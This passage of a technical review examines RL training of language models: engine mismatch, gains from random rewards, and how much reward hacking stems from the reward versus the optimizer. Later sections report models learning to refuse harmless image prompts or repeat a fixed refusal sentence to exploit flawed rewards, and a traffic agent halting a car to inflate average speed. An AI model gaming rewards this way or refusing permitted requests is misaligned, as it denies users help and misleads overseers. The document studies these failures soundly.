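An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences between the engines compound. If the training engine's probability were 1% higher at each of 500 tokens, the whole answer would be 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, times as likely. Real differences partly cancel, because the ratio of the training engine's probability to the inference engine's averages 1 over the tokens that the inference engine samples. If each token's probability were randomly 1% higher or lower, the probability of a 500-token answer would typically change by about 25%, and that of a 10,000-token answer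 by a factor of about 2.7.

### An update with no exact objective

Write $\pi_{\text{inf}}$ for the inference engine's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ for the training engine's. Without clipping or a baseline, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{inf}}}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{train}}(y)\big].$$

The update samples answers from $\pi_{\text{inf}}$ but differentiates $\log\pi_{\text{train}}$, so it is not the gradient of expected reward under either policy. The gradient for the training engine would require samples from $\pi_{\text{train}}$, while the gradient for the inference engine, whose answers the checker scores, would require differentiating $\log\pi_{\text{inf}}$. In general, the update isn't the gradient of any function, because the ratio between the two probabilities changes with the weights.

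A mismatch between the engines also makes the average update depend on the baseline. Suppose token A has a reward of 1 and token B has a reward of 0, and the training engine gives A a probability of 0.5, set by a single logistic parameter. If the inference engine samples A with the same probability, the average update is 0.25 whatever the baseline. If it samples A with probability 0.6 instead, the average update is 0.30 with a baseline of 0, 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5 and 0.20 with a baseline of 1.

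*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the distance between the actual update and the gradient for the training engine's policy is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length. One factor of length comes from adding up the errors at each token. The other comes from the text so far, which drifts further from what the training engine would have written as the answer gets longer. This is only an upper bound, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the mismatch does any harm in practice.

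### A reference run without the mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. VeXact shares the training engine's model code and uses kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

The cleanest test used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so that clipping and reused data could not affect the result. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was trained on mathematics, with either vLLM or VeXact generating the answers. With vLLM, the model improved until about step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, it kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534.

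GRPO's probability ratio uses the old probability of each token, which the code can either recompute in the training engine or take from the inference engine's records. The study tried both on a 1.7-billion-parameter dense model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With vLLM's recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4. Training with VeXact was also more stable with other random seeds, a second dataset and a small Llama model, though all the tasks were mathematics.

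Recomputing the probabilities hides the mismatch, because the ratios then describe a policy that did not generate the answers. Using the recorded probabilities makes the ratios correct, but the gradient still changes the training engine's probabilities, which may not carry over to the inference engine. To test this, the study checked whether each update in the first ten steps of a run moved its tokens' probabilities in the direction of their advantages. With vLLM, 17.3% of the tokens moved the wrong way, and with VeXact none did. The zero is surprising, because updates to other tokens could also push some tokens the wrong way through shared parameters.

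The estimated KL divergence between old and new policies is the usual warning sign, but it would not have revealed the early trouble in the run with recomputed probabilities. It stayed close to VeXact's for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

### What importance weights trade away

Importance sampling, the standard correction, multiplies each answer's gradient by $\pi_{\text{train}}(y)/\pi_{\text{inf}}(y)$. On average, this gives the exact gradient for the training engine's policy. But the ratio is a product of the ratios for every token, so a few answers with enormous ratios can dominate a batch. Many programs instead multiply each token's term by that token's own ratio, $m_t$. This is much less noisy but, like PPO's ratio, it doesn't correct for the difference in how likely the two policies were to reach that point in the answer.

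Even single-token ratios can be very large. Suppose a rare token has a probability of 1% in the inference engine and 10% in the training engine. The exact weights are then 10 for that token and 0.91 for all the others. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio by replacing $m_t$ with $\min(m_t, C)$, often with $C=2$. Masked importance sampling drops a token when its ratio passes a limit.

| Weighting | Rare token's average share (correct: 0.10) | Variance of the weight |
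|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0 |
| Exact | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Truncated at 2 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Masked above 2 | 0 | 0.008 |

Truncation removes almost all the noise here, but it also removes four fifths of the rare token's correct share. Masking discards the token entirely, which may be wise if the two policies disagree because of numerical error.

Yu and colleagues found that 99.96% of the weights' variance in a trained mixture-of-experts model came from ratios above 1. Their own rule, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), sets a limit of $1+2.3\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the training engine's probability for the token. The limit is 3.07 at $p$ = 0.1 and 1.02 at $p$ = 0.99, so it allows uncertain tokens the larger ratios that are normal for them. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics, with three random seeds each, and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks:

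| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 in place of BF16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated at 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Masked outside an interval | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS scores highest on all three models, but beats masking by less than one point on each. Uncorrected training improved every model here, so these runs provide little evidence about the collapses seen elsewhere.

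A badly placed limit on the ratios did far more harm than the mismatch. Truncating every ratio at 1.13 left the first model at 8.9%, compared with 31.0% without correction. This limit affected about the same share of tokens as CIS (4.3% compared with 3.8%), but mostly tokens the model was uncertain about.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tested which corrections bring training with vLLM closest to training with VeXact, which has no mismatch. The best correction combined truncated token weights with a rule that drops a whole answer if its accumulated mismatch is too large, and its training curve closely followed VeXact's. Without such a reference, engineers have to choose the limits for truncating weights and dropping answers largely by trial and error.

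### Answers from an older version of the model

Many systems save time by generating answers while training continues, or by taking several updates on one large batch. The answers then come from weights that are one or more updates old. Copying the current weights to the inference engine removes this staleness but not the numerical mismatch.

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) took 1,024 updates on each batch instead of the typical four. With the standard clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, more and more tokens stopped contributing to the gradient, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed.

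They traced the collapse to wrong answers containing a token that was at least 10,000 times less likely under the current policy than under the policy that sampled it. Leaving the tokens after it out of the gradient helped, even when the unlikely token stayed in, but leaving out only the unlikely token did not.

Token-level ratios ignore how much the probability of the preceding text has changed. Suppose a later token has a ratio of 0.9 but follows text that is now 10,000 times less likely. GRPO still gives the token a weight of 0.9, while an exact correction would give it 0.00009. The update therefore adjusts what the model would write in situations it now rarely reaches, which also changes what it writes in other situations because they share parameters.

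Tian and colleagues therefore drop any wrong answer that contains such a token. With this rule and the wider clipping range, training was 1.53 times as fast on average across five models, and average accuracy matched or exceeded standard GRPO's on four of them. Their result suggests that how stale the answers are matters less than how the algorithm handles the few that have become very unlikely.

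### Cheaper sampling, larger mismatch

Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 makes generation faster but increases the mismatch. When Qiu and colleagues used an 8-bit format, FP8, in the inference engine, generation sped up by 10% to 20% for an 8-billion-parameter dense model and by 30% to 50% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. For the dense model, also using FP8 for the KV cache, which stores data about earlier tokens for reuse, brought the gain to 44%. The dense model's accuracy stayed close to that of the 16-bit format, BF16, with importance weights truncated at 2, but fell noticeably without the weights.

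In a later experiment, the mixture-of-experts model was trained in BF16 and sampled in FP8. The KL divergence between the engines rose above 5 around step 700, and the run crashed despite the truncated weights. With FP8 in both engines, training stayed close to the BF16 baseline because the training engine matched the sampler more closely, even though it was less precise. The crash qualifies the paper's summary that FP8 sampling with such corrections preserves learning across dense and mixture-of-experts models.

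Some low-precision failures have a different cause. In the same study, a run with FP8 in both engines collapsed after about 500 steps because the FP8 format used for gradients had too small a range, and many values in the expert layers exceeded it. Switching the gradients to an FP8 format with a wider range fixed the problem.

Verma measured the divergence per token for several ways of compressing the sampler. It was 7.61 for an FP8 KV cache on a 14-billion-parameter model. On a 32-billion-parameter model, it was 6.86 for AWQ, which stores weights in 4 bits, and 0.0055 for W8A8, which uses 8-bit integers for weights and activations. In a mixture-of-experts model under AWQ, 31% of tokens went to a different top expert, even though the router was uncompressed. The largest ratio between the two probabilities of a token was about 825.

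These are small tests by one practitioner, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. A divergence of 7.61 means the two probabilities typically differ by a factor of about 2,000 at every token, which looks more like a faulty setup than ordinary rounding. Qiu and colleagues trained successfully with an FP8 KV cache and truncated weights, but they recalibrated the cache's scale after every update, which may explain the difference. Verma also calls W8A8 about 50 times cleaner than AWQ, but the two divergences differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

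Before using a compression method, Verma requires that the divergence be below 0.05 per token, that training steps get faster, and that a model trained briefly with the method hold up on held-out problems. The divergence limit is loose for long answers, since 0.05 per token adds up to 50 over 1,000 tokens.

### Three explanations and three repairs

Researchers disagree about what kind of problem this is. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) treats it as numerical error, arguing that BF16's rounding is a root cause and that using FP16 in both engines greatly reduces the divergence. Later tests found less benefit. Yu and colleagues found FP16 at most 0.3 points better than no correction, perhaps because the engines could still pick different experts. Zhang and colleagues saw a run collapse under FP16 much as it had under BF16. The VeXact results support the broader claim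 that removing the numerical difference can stabilize training, but FP16 only reduces the difference.

Zhang and colleagues instead see the problem as unstable optimization. Their 4-billion-parameter model collapsed at about step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch, although neither engine had changed. Since a low rate slows early progress, they start with the normal rate and later halve it at regular intervals, down to a tenth of its starting value. They base the interval on when answers suddenly become longer, which happened near step 110 in the 4-billion-parameter model and step 90 in an 8-billion-parameter one. Intervals about 1.8 times as long, 204 and 160 steps, worked best. With these intervals, both runs stayed stable.

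Part of the rise in their mismatch measure may come from the answers' length, because the measure adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer. The interval is also based on two models from one family. But the learning-rate result is compatible with the VeXact result, because mismatch may distort the updates, which may then move the weights to values where rounding matters more. Smaller steps or matching engines could each break this cycle. Neither study tested the other's remedy, so the evidence doesn't show which of the two matters more.

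Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, accept the mismatch and change the algorithm. Their method, OAPL, uses no importance weights. For each answer $y$ in a group of $G$, it minimizes

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{inf}}(y)}-\big(R(y)-V\big)\Big)^2,\qquad V=\beta\log\Big(\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{R(y_i)/\beta}\Big).$$

If $V$ is exact, the policy that minimizes this loss is proportional to $\pi_{\text{inf}}\,e^{R/\beta}$. This policy also maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the inference engine's policy. OAPL's stated objective therefore allows for sampling from another policy, at least until the next copy of the weights changes $\pi_{\text{inf}}$.

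On three sets of competition mathematics problems, OAPL beat GRPO with importance weights, even though OAPL copied the trained model's weights to the sampler only every 50 updates and GRPO's answers came from a model at most one update old. On programming problems, with a lag of about 400 updates, OAPL matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a model trained with a version of GRPO, and used about 200,000 sampled answers compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints on the programming test, which favours OAPL somewhat.

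However, the code departs from the derivation by using one β to compute $V$ and another in the loss. In the hyperparameter search on mathematics, β was 1 or 5 for $V$ and 0.01 or 0.001 for the loss. Suppose half the answers are correct, with β at 1 for $V$ and 0.01 for the loss. Then $V$ is 0.62, and a perfect fit would make every correct answer $e^{38}$ times as likely. But correct answers already have half the probability, so their total can at most double. No policy can fit these targets, so the formula for the best policy no longer describes the result of training. The experiments show that the method tolerates old data, but they don't test the objective in the derivation.

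OAPL also fits the training engine's probabilities, but the inference engine generates the next batch. A numerical difference between the two engines can still make the model behave differently from what it learned, the same problem the VeXact study found with recorded probabilities.

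## Why can a model change when its reward is random?

Suppose the training code ignores each answer and sets its reward to 1 or 0 by a coin flip. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0.5, so there is nothing to maximize. If models still change in a consistent direction, the optimizer must be the cause. This also makes a run with random rewards useful as a control in an audit.

Plain REINFORCE supplies no such push. The reward $R$ is independent of the answer $y$, so the average update splits into two factors:

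$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}[R]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}[R]\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=0.$$

The last sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. GRPO without clipping gives the same result, even when it divides by the standard deviation or by answer length, because the scores remain unrelated to the answers. A model that is usually right will mostly be rewarded for right answers, but most of its unrewarded answers are right too, so the two effects cancel.

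The average covers all possible coin flips, but a training run gets only one sequence of them. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that the average gradient is zero but its variance is not, so the weights wander. They add that this wandering can shift average behaviour. Suppose a model writes computer code in 90% of its answers, and a single logistic parameter sets that share. Raising the parameter by 0.5 gives 93.7%, and lowering it by 0.5 gives 84.5%. The average of the two is 89.1%, so noise alone makes a very common behaviour slightly less common on average.

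### Large gains from a coin flip

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, using five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
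| Incorrect | A wrong answer that the untrained model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Only the coin flip is unrelated to the answer. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward eventually gave similar gains, even though more than 98% of groups then contain no reward and contribute nothing to the update.

The gains depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models barely improved or got worse with the random, format and incorrect rewards. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, the gains from the four rewards other than the correct one ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

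Shao and colleagues trace much of the improvement to a habit the model already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and then made up the output, because it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain. Forcing every answer to begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

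### How clipping could favour common behaviour

The proposed cause is PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses and which lets the probabilities of likely tokens rise more than those of rare ones. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1 before its gradient becomes zero, while a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002.

Random rewards make the effect of clipping easier to isolate because, while a token's probability ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, the upward push from rewarded answers and the downward push from unrewarded ones cancel on average. Clipping removes the upward push when the ratio is above 1.2 and the downward push when it is below 0.8, leaving only the opposite push in each case.

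A token with probability 0.85 can never reach 1.2 times that value, so clipping can only push it up. A rare token reaches the upper limit easily. Suppose a token starts at 0.1, and earlier updates on the same batch have moved it to either 0.121 or 0.082, which are equal steps in a logistic parameter. Its ratio is 1.21 in the first case, where only the downward push remains, and 0.82 in the second, where the pushes cancel. On average, then, clipping lowers the rare token and raises its more likely alternatives. (The argument assumes that an answer's own reward has not yet affected its ratio, which holds if the code uses each answer in only one update.)

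Shao and colleagues tested this by disabling clipping. With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose during training, and so did the share of answers containing code. Without clipping, the average probability stayed roughly level and accuracy did not improve on average. But some runs without clipping still reached high accuracy, so they called the mechanism a conjecture in the first version of the paper, from June 2025. They are firmer in the abstract of the February 2026 revision, where they write that they show the bias.

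### Gains without clipping

As noted earlier, the clip does nothing if the code makes a single update per batch, so an experiment can remove the effect of clipping this way without changing the loss. The code must also compute the old and new probabilities in the same way. Two engines can compute different values for the same probability, so engineers should log how many ratios fall outside the limits.

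Shao and colleagues ran this check by matching the update size to the batch size, and accuracy stayed within a stable range. But these runs made only an eighth as many updates, so the models had less opportunity to change. In a set of 55 runs by Mao and colleagues, gains still occurred even though no ratio left the range from 0.8 to 1.2 in 27,500 steps, so clipping is not necessary for a gain.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion by repeating the original experiment several times with and without the clip. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. When they tightened the limit from 20% to 15% or 10%, some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones still ended near 70% accuracy. They report that their setup differed from the original only in its prompt, which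 asks for a boxed answer, but Shao and colleagues list the same request in their own default prompt.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiments. They calculate that the unclipped part of the surrogate is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping can't supply a meaningful signal. But with random rewards the unclipped part averages zero, so it contributes only noise. Accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a consistent bias from clipping grows in proportion to the number of steps. A bias one seventeenth as large as the noise in each step would equal the accumulated noise after 17² = 289 steps, and the original runs lasted 300. The true bias may be much smaller than that, but the ratio alone doesn't rule out a meaningful effect from clipping.

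Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. In a group of $G$ answers with $n$ correct, the total advantage of the correct answers is lower under random rewards than under correct ones, by $n(G-n)/G$ on average. In a group of 16, the difference is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 3 when 12 are. The average push towards correct answers under random rewards is still zero for every $n$, so the formula can help explain why strong models have steadier training curves, but not why their accuracy rises.

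The checkpoint being trained also matters. Mao and colleagues took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after, when the training data had become more focused on particular tasks. They trained both on the same stored answers with the same coin flips, 16 times for each set of answers. When trained on answers written by the later checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

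### Prompts and answer formats

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. Shao and colleagues found that putting meaningless Latin placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 68.8% without training, almost as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the scores in this and other papers against official or standardized evaluations. They argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a good prompt, which requires no training.

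Oertell and colleagues also argued in 2025 that the gains come from heuristics in the algorithm and artifacts of the evaluation. Chen and colleagues reported that random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. But they used a learning rate one fifth as high as the original study's, smaller batches, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The lower learning rate should make both random drift and any push from clipping much weaker, so their experiments are a poor test of whether the original result was real.

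Grading can create apparent gains too. Mao and colleagues used a lenient grader that accepted the last number in an answer if it found no clearer one. Fifteen of their random-reward runs on arithmetic ended at 50% or higher. Under a strict grader that accepted only the requested answer line, all fifteen fell below 50%, and eleven scored zero. The models did produce more correct numbers, but they often ignored the requested format.

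The lenient grader also made some starting scores too low. One OLMo-3 checkpoint scored 15.5% before reinforcement learning, partly because it kept writing new questions after its answer. When the grader ignored the extra text, the score was 53%. A model that only learned to stop sooner could appear to have become much better at arithmetic.

### Memorized test problems

Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have been trained on many of the test problems. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a study in which the model was given 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark of problems that were not in the model's training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Together with the small gains on AIME 2025, these results are good evidence that memorization contributed to the headline result.

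Memorized answers do not explain all the gains, since Mao and colleagues also saw them on newly generated arithmetic problems. OLMo-2's later training data included similar school problems, however, so the methods were already familiar. Chen and colleagues also report gains with QwQ-32B and with a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. QwQ and Qwen come from the same developer, so the Llama model is the main evidence from another family. But Chen and colleagues' paper describes this model's base and teacher as contaminated in one place and the Llama family as uncontaminated in another.

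Memorizing solutions from contaminated data can explain why a model has correct answers that training might bring out, but not why an update unrelated to correctness would bring them out. Clipping is meant to explain that second effect.

### Random drift

Chance is one possible reason, and its effects can be large, as the runs by Mao and colleagues show. Starting from one OLMo-2 checkpoint with 13.5% accuracy, eight runs with different coin-flip rewards ended at 2.5%, 5%, 16%, 17.5%, 59%, 67.5%, 77% and 77.5%. Across all 96 runs from the twelve later checkpoints, average accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 22.2%, and more than half of the runs ended below their starting point. The paper's main charts show the best run's accuracy for each checkpoint, which tends to rise as more runs are added even if the average doesn't.

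The effect of the drift depends on the training prompts. In one experiment, each prompt contained the usual instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens. Accuracy started at 20.5% and ended between 0% and 68.5% across 32 runs, with an average of 17.5%. With only the random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%, although the weights changed by a similar amount. Random updates seem to affect mathematical answers mainly when the training prompts lead the model to attempt mathematics.

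Besides the random reward, two things in these runs could move the model in a consistent direction, though neither uses information about correctness. First, the loss included a small K1 penalty, which was absent from the runs with correct rewards. As discussed earlier, that term averages zero only if the answers come from the exact policy, and here the code sampled only from the most likely tokens, which together held 95% of the probability. Second, Adam's steps depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one.

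### The push towards likely answers

The evidence that clipping has an effect is stronger for entropy than for accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. This fits the rise in token probabilities that Shao and colleagues saw only with clipping. To explain why entropy can rise without clipping, Chen and colleagues calculate that in a choice between two options, small random updates raise entropy on average if the likelier option has a probability above about 82%, and lower it otherwise. Language models give many of their tokens a very high probability, so noise can raise their overall entropy, as in the example of the 90% habit.

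Clipping therefore slightly biases GRPO towards answers that the model already prefers, even when the reward contains no information. The resulting drop in entropy does not reliably improve accuracy. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems with random rewards, entropy still fell with clipping, but accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

Whether training on random rewards helps depends on what the model already does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is more accurate when it writes code, so training it to do so more often can raise its score. Shao and colleagues found the opposite in a fine-tuned OLMo-2 model, which wrote code in 98% of its answers but got only 21% of those right, compared with 40% of its answers without code.

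## How much misbehaviour comes from the optimizer and how much from the reward?

The written reward cannot cause length bias or a consistent change under random rewards. In most training runs, the trained model's misbehaviour is harder to interpret because the reward is informative but flawed and the optimizer also departs from its stated objective. It would be useful to know how much of the misbehaviour each causes.

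An experiment can only measure something narrower. If engineers keep the reward and swap the optimizer, the change in behaviour is the optimizer's effect under that reward. If they keep the optimizer and swap the reward, they get the reward's effect under that optimizer. To compare the two effects, they need all four combinations. The hacking rates in this table are invented:

| Invented hacking rates | Original optimizer | Repaired optimizer |
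|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 60% | 30% |
| Repaired reward | 15% | 10% |

Repairing both the reward and the optimizer lowers the misbehaviour rate by 50 points. If the engineers repair the reward first, the rate falls by 45 points and repairing the optimizer removes only 5 more, so the reward seems to cause 90% of the problem. If they repair the optimizer first, the rate falls by 30 points and repairing the reward removes another 20, so the reward seems to cause only 40%. Both calculations use the same four rates, and the shares differ only because the order of repair differs.

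Averaging the two orders gives 65%, but a different repaired reward or second optimizer would give another figure. The share is fixed only if repairing the reward removes the same number of points under either optimizer. The same problem arose with PPO's undocumented steps, which accounted for either 52% or all of PPO's gain over TRPO on Walker2d, depending on the order.

The shares of misbehaviour attributed to the reward and the optimizer can also add up to more than 100%. If a flawed reward function rewards an exploit that only one of two optimizers finds, then fixing either the reward or the optimizer removes all of the misbehaviour, so each has a 100% share.

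### Changing the reward under one algorithm

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the reward and the algorithm in separate experiments. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read both images and text, in sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt combined an image with a request, and the intended behaviour was to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

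The reward experiments all used GRPO. An outcome-only reward checked the reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and compared the result with the prompt's risk label. Refusing a risky prompt scored +3 and answering it −3, while answering a harmless prompt scored +1.5 and refusing it −1.5. Small terms also penalized length and repetition.

With these numbers, a model that can't tell the prompts apart gets more reward on average by refusing whenever the chance that a prompt is risky exceeds one third, and 36% of the clear-cut training prompts were risky. Ignoring the small extra terms, a model that refused everything would average +0.12, and one that answered everything would average −0.12. But blanket refusal is far from the best policy under this reward, because a model that told the two kinds of prompt apart would average about +2.

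Another flaw of the outcome-only reward is that it never checks what an answer says. On a harmless prompt, any six-word reply without a refusal phrase scores higher than a careful paragraph, because the reward subtracts 0.01 for each word.

The answer-aware reward halved the weight of the refusal scores, which it also made slightly smaller, and added up to 3 points for containing the words of a reference answer. A further version gave credit for naming things visible in the image, checked by matching keywords, and penalized words found in neither the reference nor the image list. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged the trained models' replies. It marked a reply as hacking if, for example, it refused unnecessarily or ignored the question. The hacking rates on clear-cut prompts were:

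| Model size (parameters) | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Answer-aware with image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

With the algorithm fixed, a better reward reduced hacking by 17.1 points in the smallest model and 6.4 points in the largest. The proportional reductions were 40% and 35%, so the reward mattered much less in the largest model only if the effect is measured in points. By either measure, the reward's effect differed between models even under the same algorithm.

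The same judge also scored each reply against the model's reply from before reinforcement learning. For the largest model, it rated 54.9% of replies worse after training on the outcome-only reward and 26.4% worse after training on the answer-aware one. The average score fell by 0.64 on a ten-point scale with the outcome-only reward and rose by 0.22 with the answer-aware reward.

Yao and colleagues give another reason to think that training creates failures instead of merely leaving old ones in place, though the comparison of scores before and after training is better evidence. They look only at prompts on which the trained model earns more written reward than its predecessor did, and in several settings hacking is more common on those prompts than overall. This shows that the reward favours hacking, but the hacking may not be new, because they don't check whether the predecessor's reply was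 already a hack.

Adding prompts of ambiguous risk raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward, which gives 2 points for refusing such a prompt and 0.5 for answering it. Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to the reward's design, not the difficulty of the data. But hacking also rose, from 25.5% to 30.6%, under the answer-aware reward, which scores answering these prompts above refusing them. The ambiguous prompts were also in the test set, so difficulty could explain part of the rise.

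The last column of the table shows slightly more hacking than the answer-aware column at every size. With 320 test prompts, a gap of two or three points could be chance at any one size, though the consistent direction makes that less likely overall. On questions about charts, image evidence lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5% when a model, rather than a keyword list, checked it. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether such evidence helps depends on how reliable the checker is. That is plausible, but the task changed along with the checker. Qwen3-VL-235B also both checked the evidence in training and served as the study's judge, so it could favour replies trained to satisfy it.

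### When the best policy is the hack

The comparison of algorithms used a different reward, designed to be as exploitable as possible. It gave +5 for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", +1 for other replies containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for long replies. The reward did not depend on whether the prompt was risky.

Yao and colleagues trained models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO, DAPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO takes each answer's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other answers in its group, without dividing by the standard deviation.

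| Algorithm | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across the three sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across the three sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2 billion, 48.5% at 4 billion, 45.5% at 8 billion |

They call GRPO the safest choice when the reward may be unreliable. But the policy that maximizes this reward in expectation repeats the refusal sentence on every prompt, so an algorithm that hacks less has either optimized the written reward less well or not finished optimizing it. In the smallest model, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest.

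If the judge doesn't count correct refusals as hacking, a policy that always refuses would be hacking on every harmless prompt and none of the risky ones, so its hacking rate would equal the share of harmless prompts in the test. RLOO's rate hardly changed with model size, which may mean it was already near that ceiling.

The scale of the advantages could explain some of the difference. Suppose one answer in a group of eight contains the exact sentence and earns 5, while the other seven earn −1. RLOO gives the winning answer an advantage of 6. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation of 1.98, which gives an advantage of 2.6. Both algorithms used the same learning rate and the same coefficient for the penalty on moving away from the reference model, so the penalty was stronger relative to the reward in GRPO. Raising GRPO's learning rate or weakening its penalty might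 lead to much more hacking.

Changing the algorithm also changed other things. RLOO's penalty was part of the reward, which can change the penalty's gradient. Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with size to its separate upper and lower clipping limits, but their listed settings give a single clipping range of 0.2. Their explanation is still a guess, because no run changed only the clipping.

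Changing the reward made a difference of 17 points, and GRPO and RLOO differed by 14 to 20 points in the smallest model. These figures don't show that the two causes are about equal, because the experiments used different rewards, prompts, starting models and training settings. For example, nobody trained RLOO on the answer-aware reward. A fairer test of the algorithms would use a reward that good behaviour can also maximize, or compare hacking rates at the same level of written reward.

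### More capable agents and wrong rewards

In an older study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept the reward fixed and made the agent more capable. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each flawed reward with a true reward that represented the intended goal. They varied network size by factors of a hundred to ten thousand, and in some tasks they also varied training length, action precision or observation quality.

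In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the written reward measured average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with large networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic moving.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 19 cars travel at 30 metres per second if the last car never moves, and all 20 travel at 28 if it merges. The average speed is 28 with the merge and 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5 without it. A reward for average speed is therefore higher when the last car stays still, even though its passengers never reach their destination.

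The true reward fell with five of the nine flawed rewards, and in four of those cases the behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. An engineer who had tested only smaller networks would have had little warning. The true reward did not fall with the other four flawed rewards. In Riverraid, for instance, larger networks rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also got higher game scores, because planes that survived longer passed more checkpoints.

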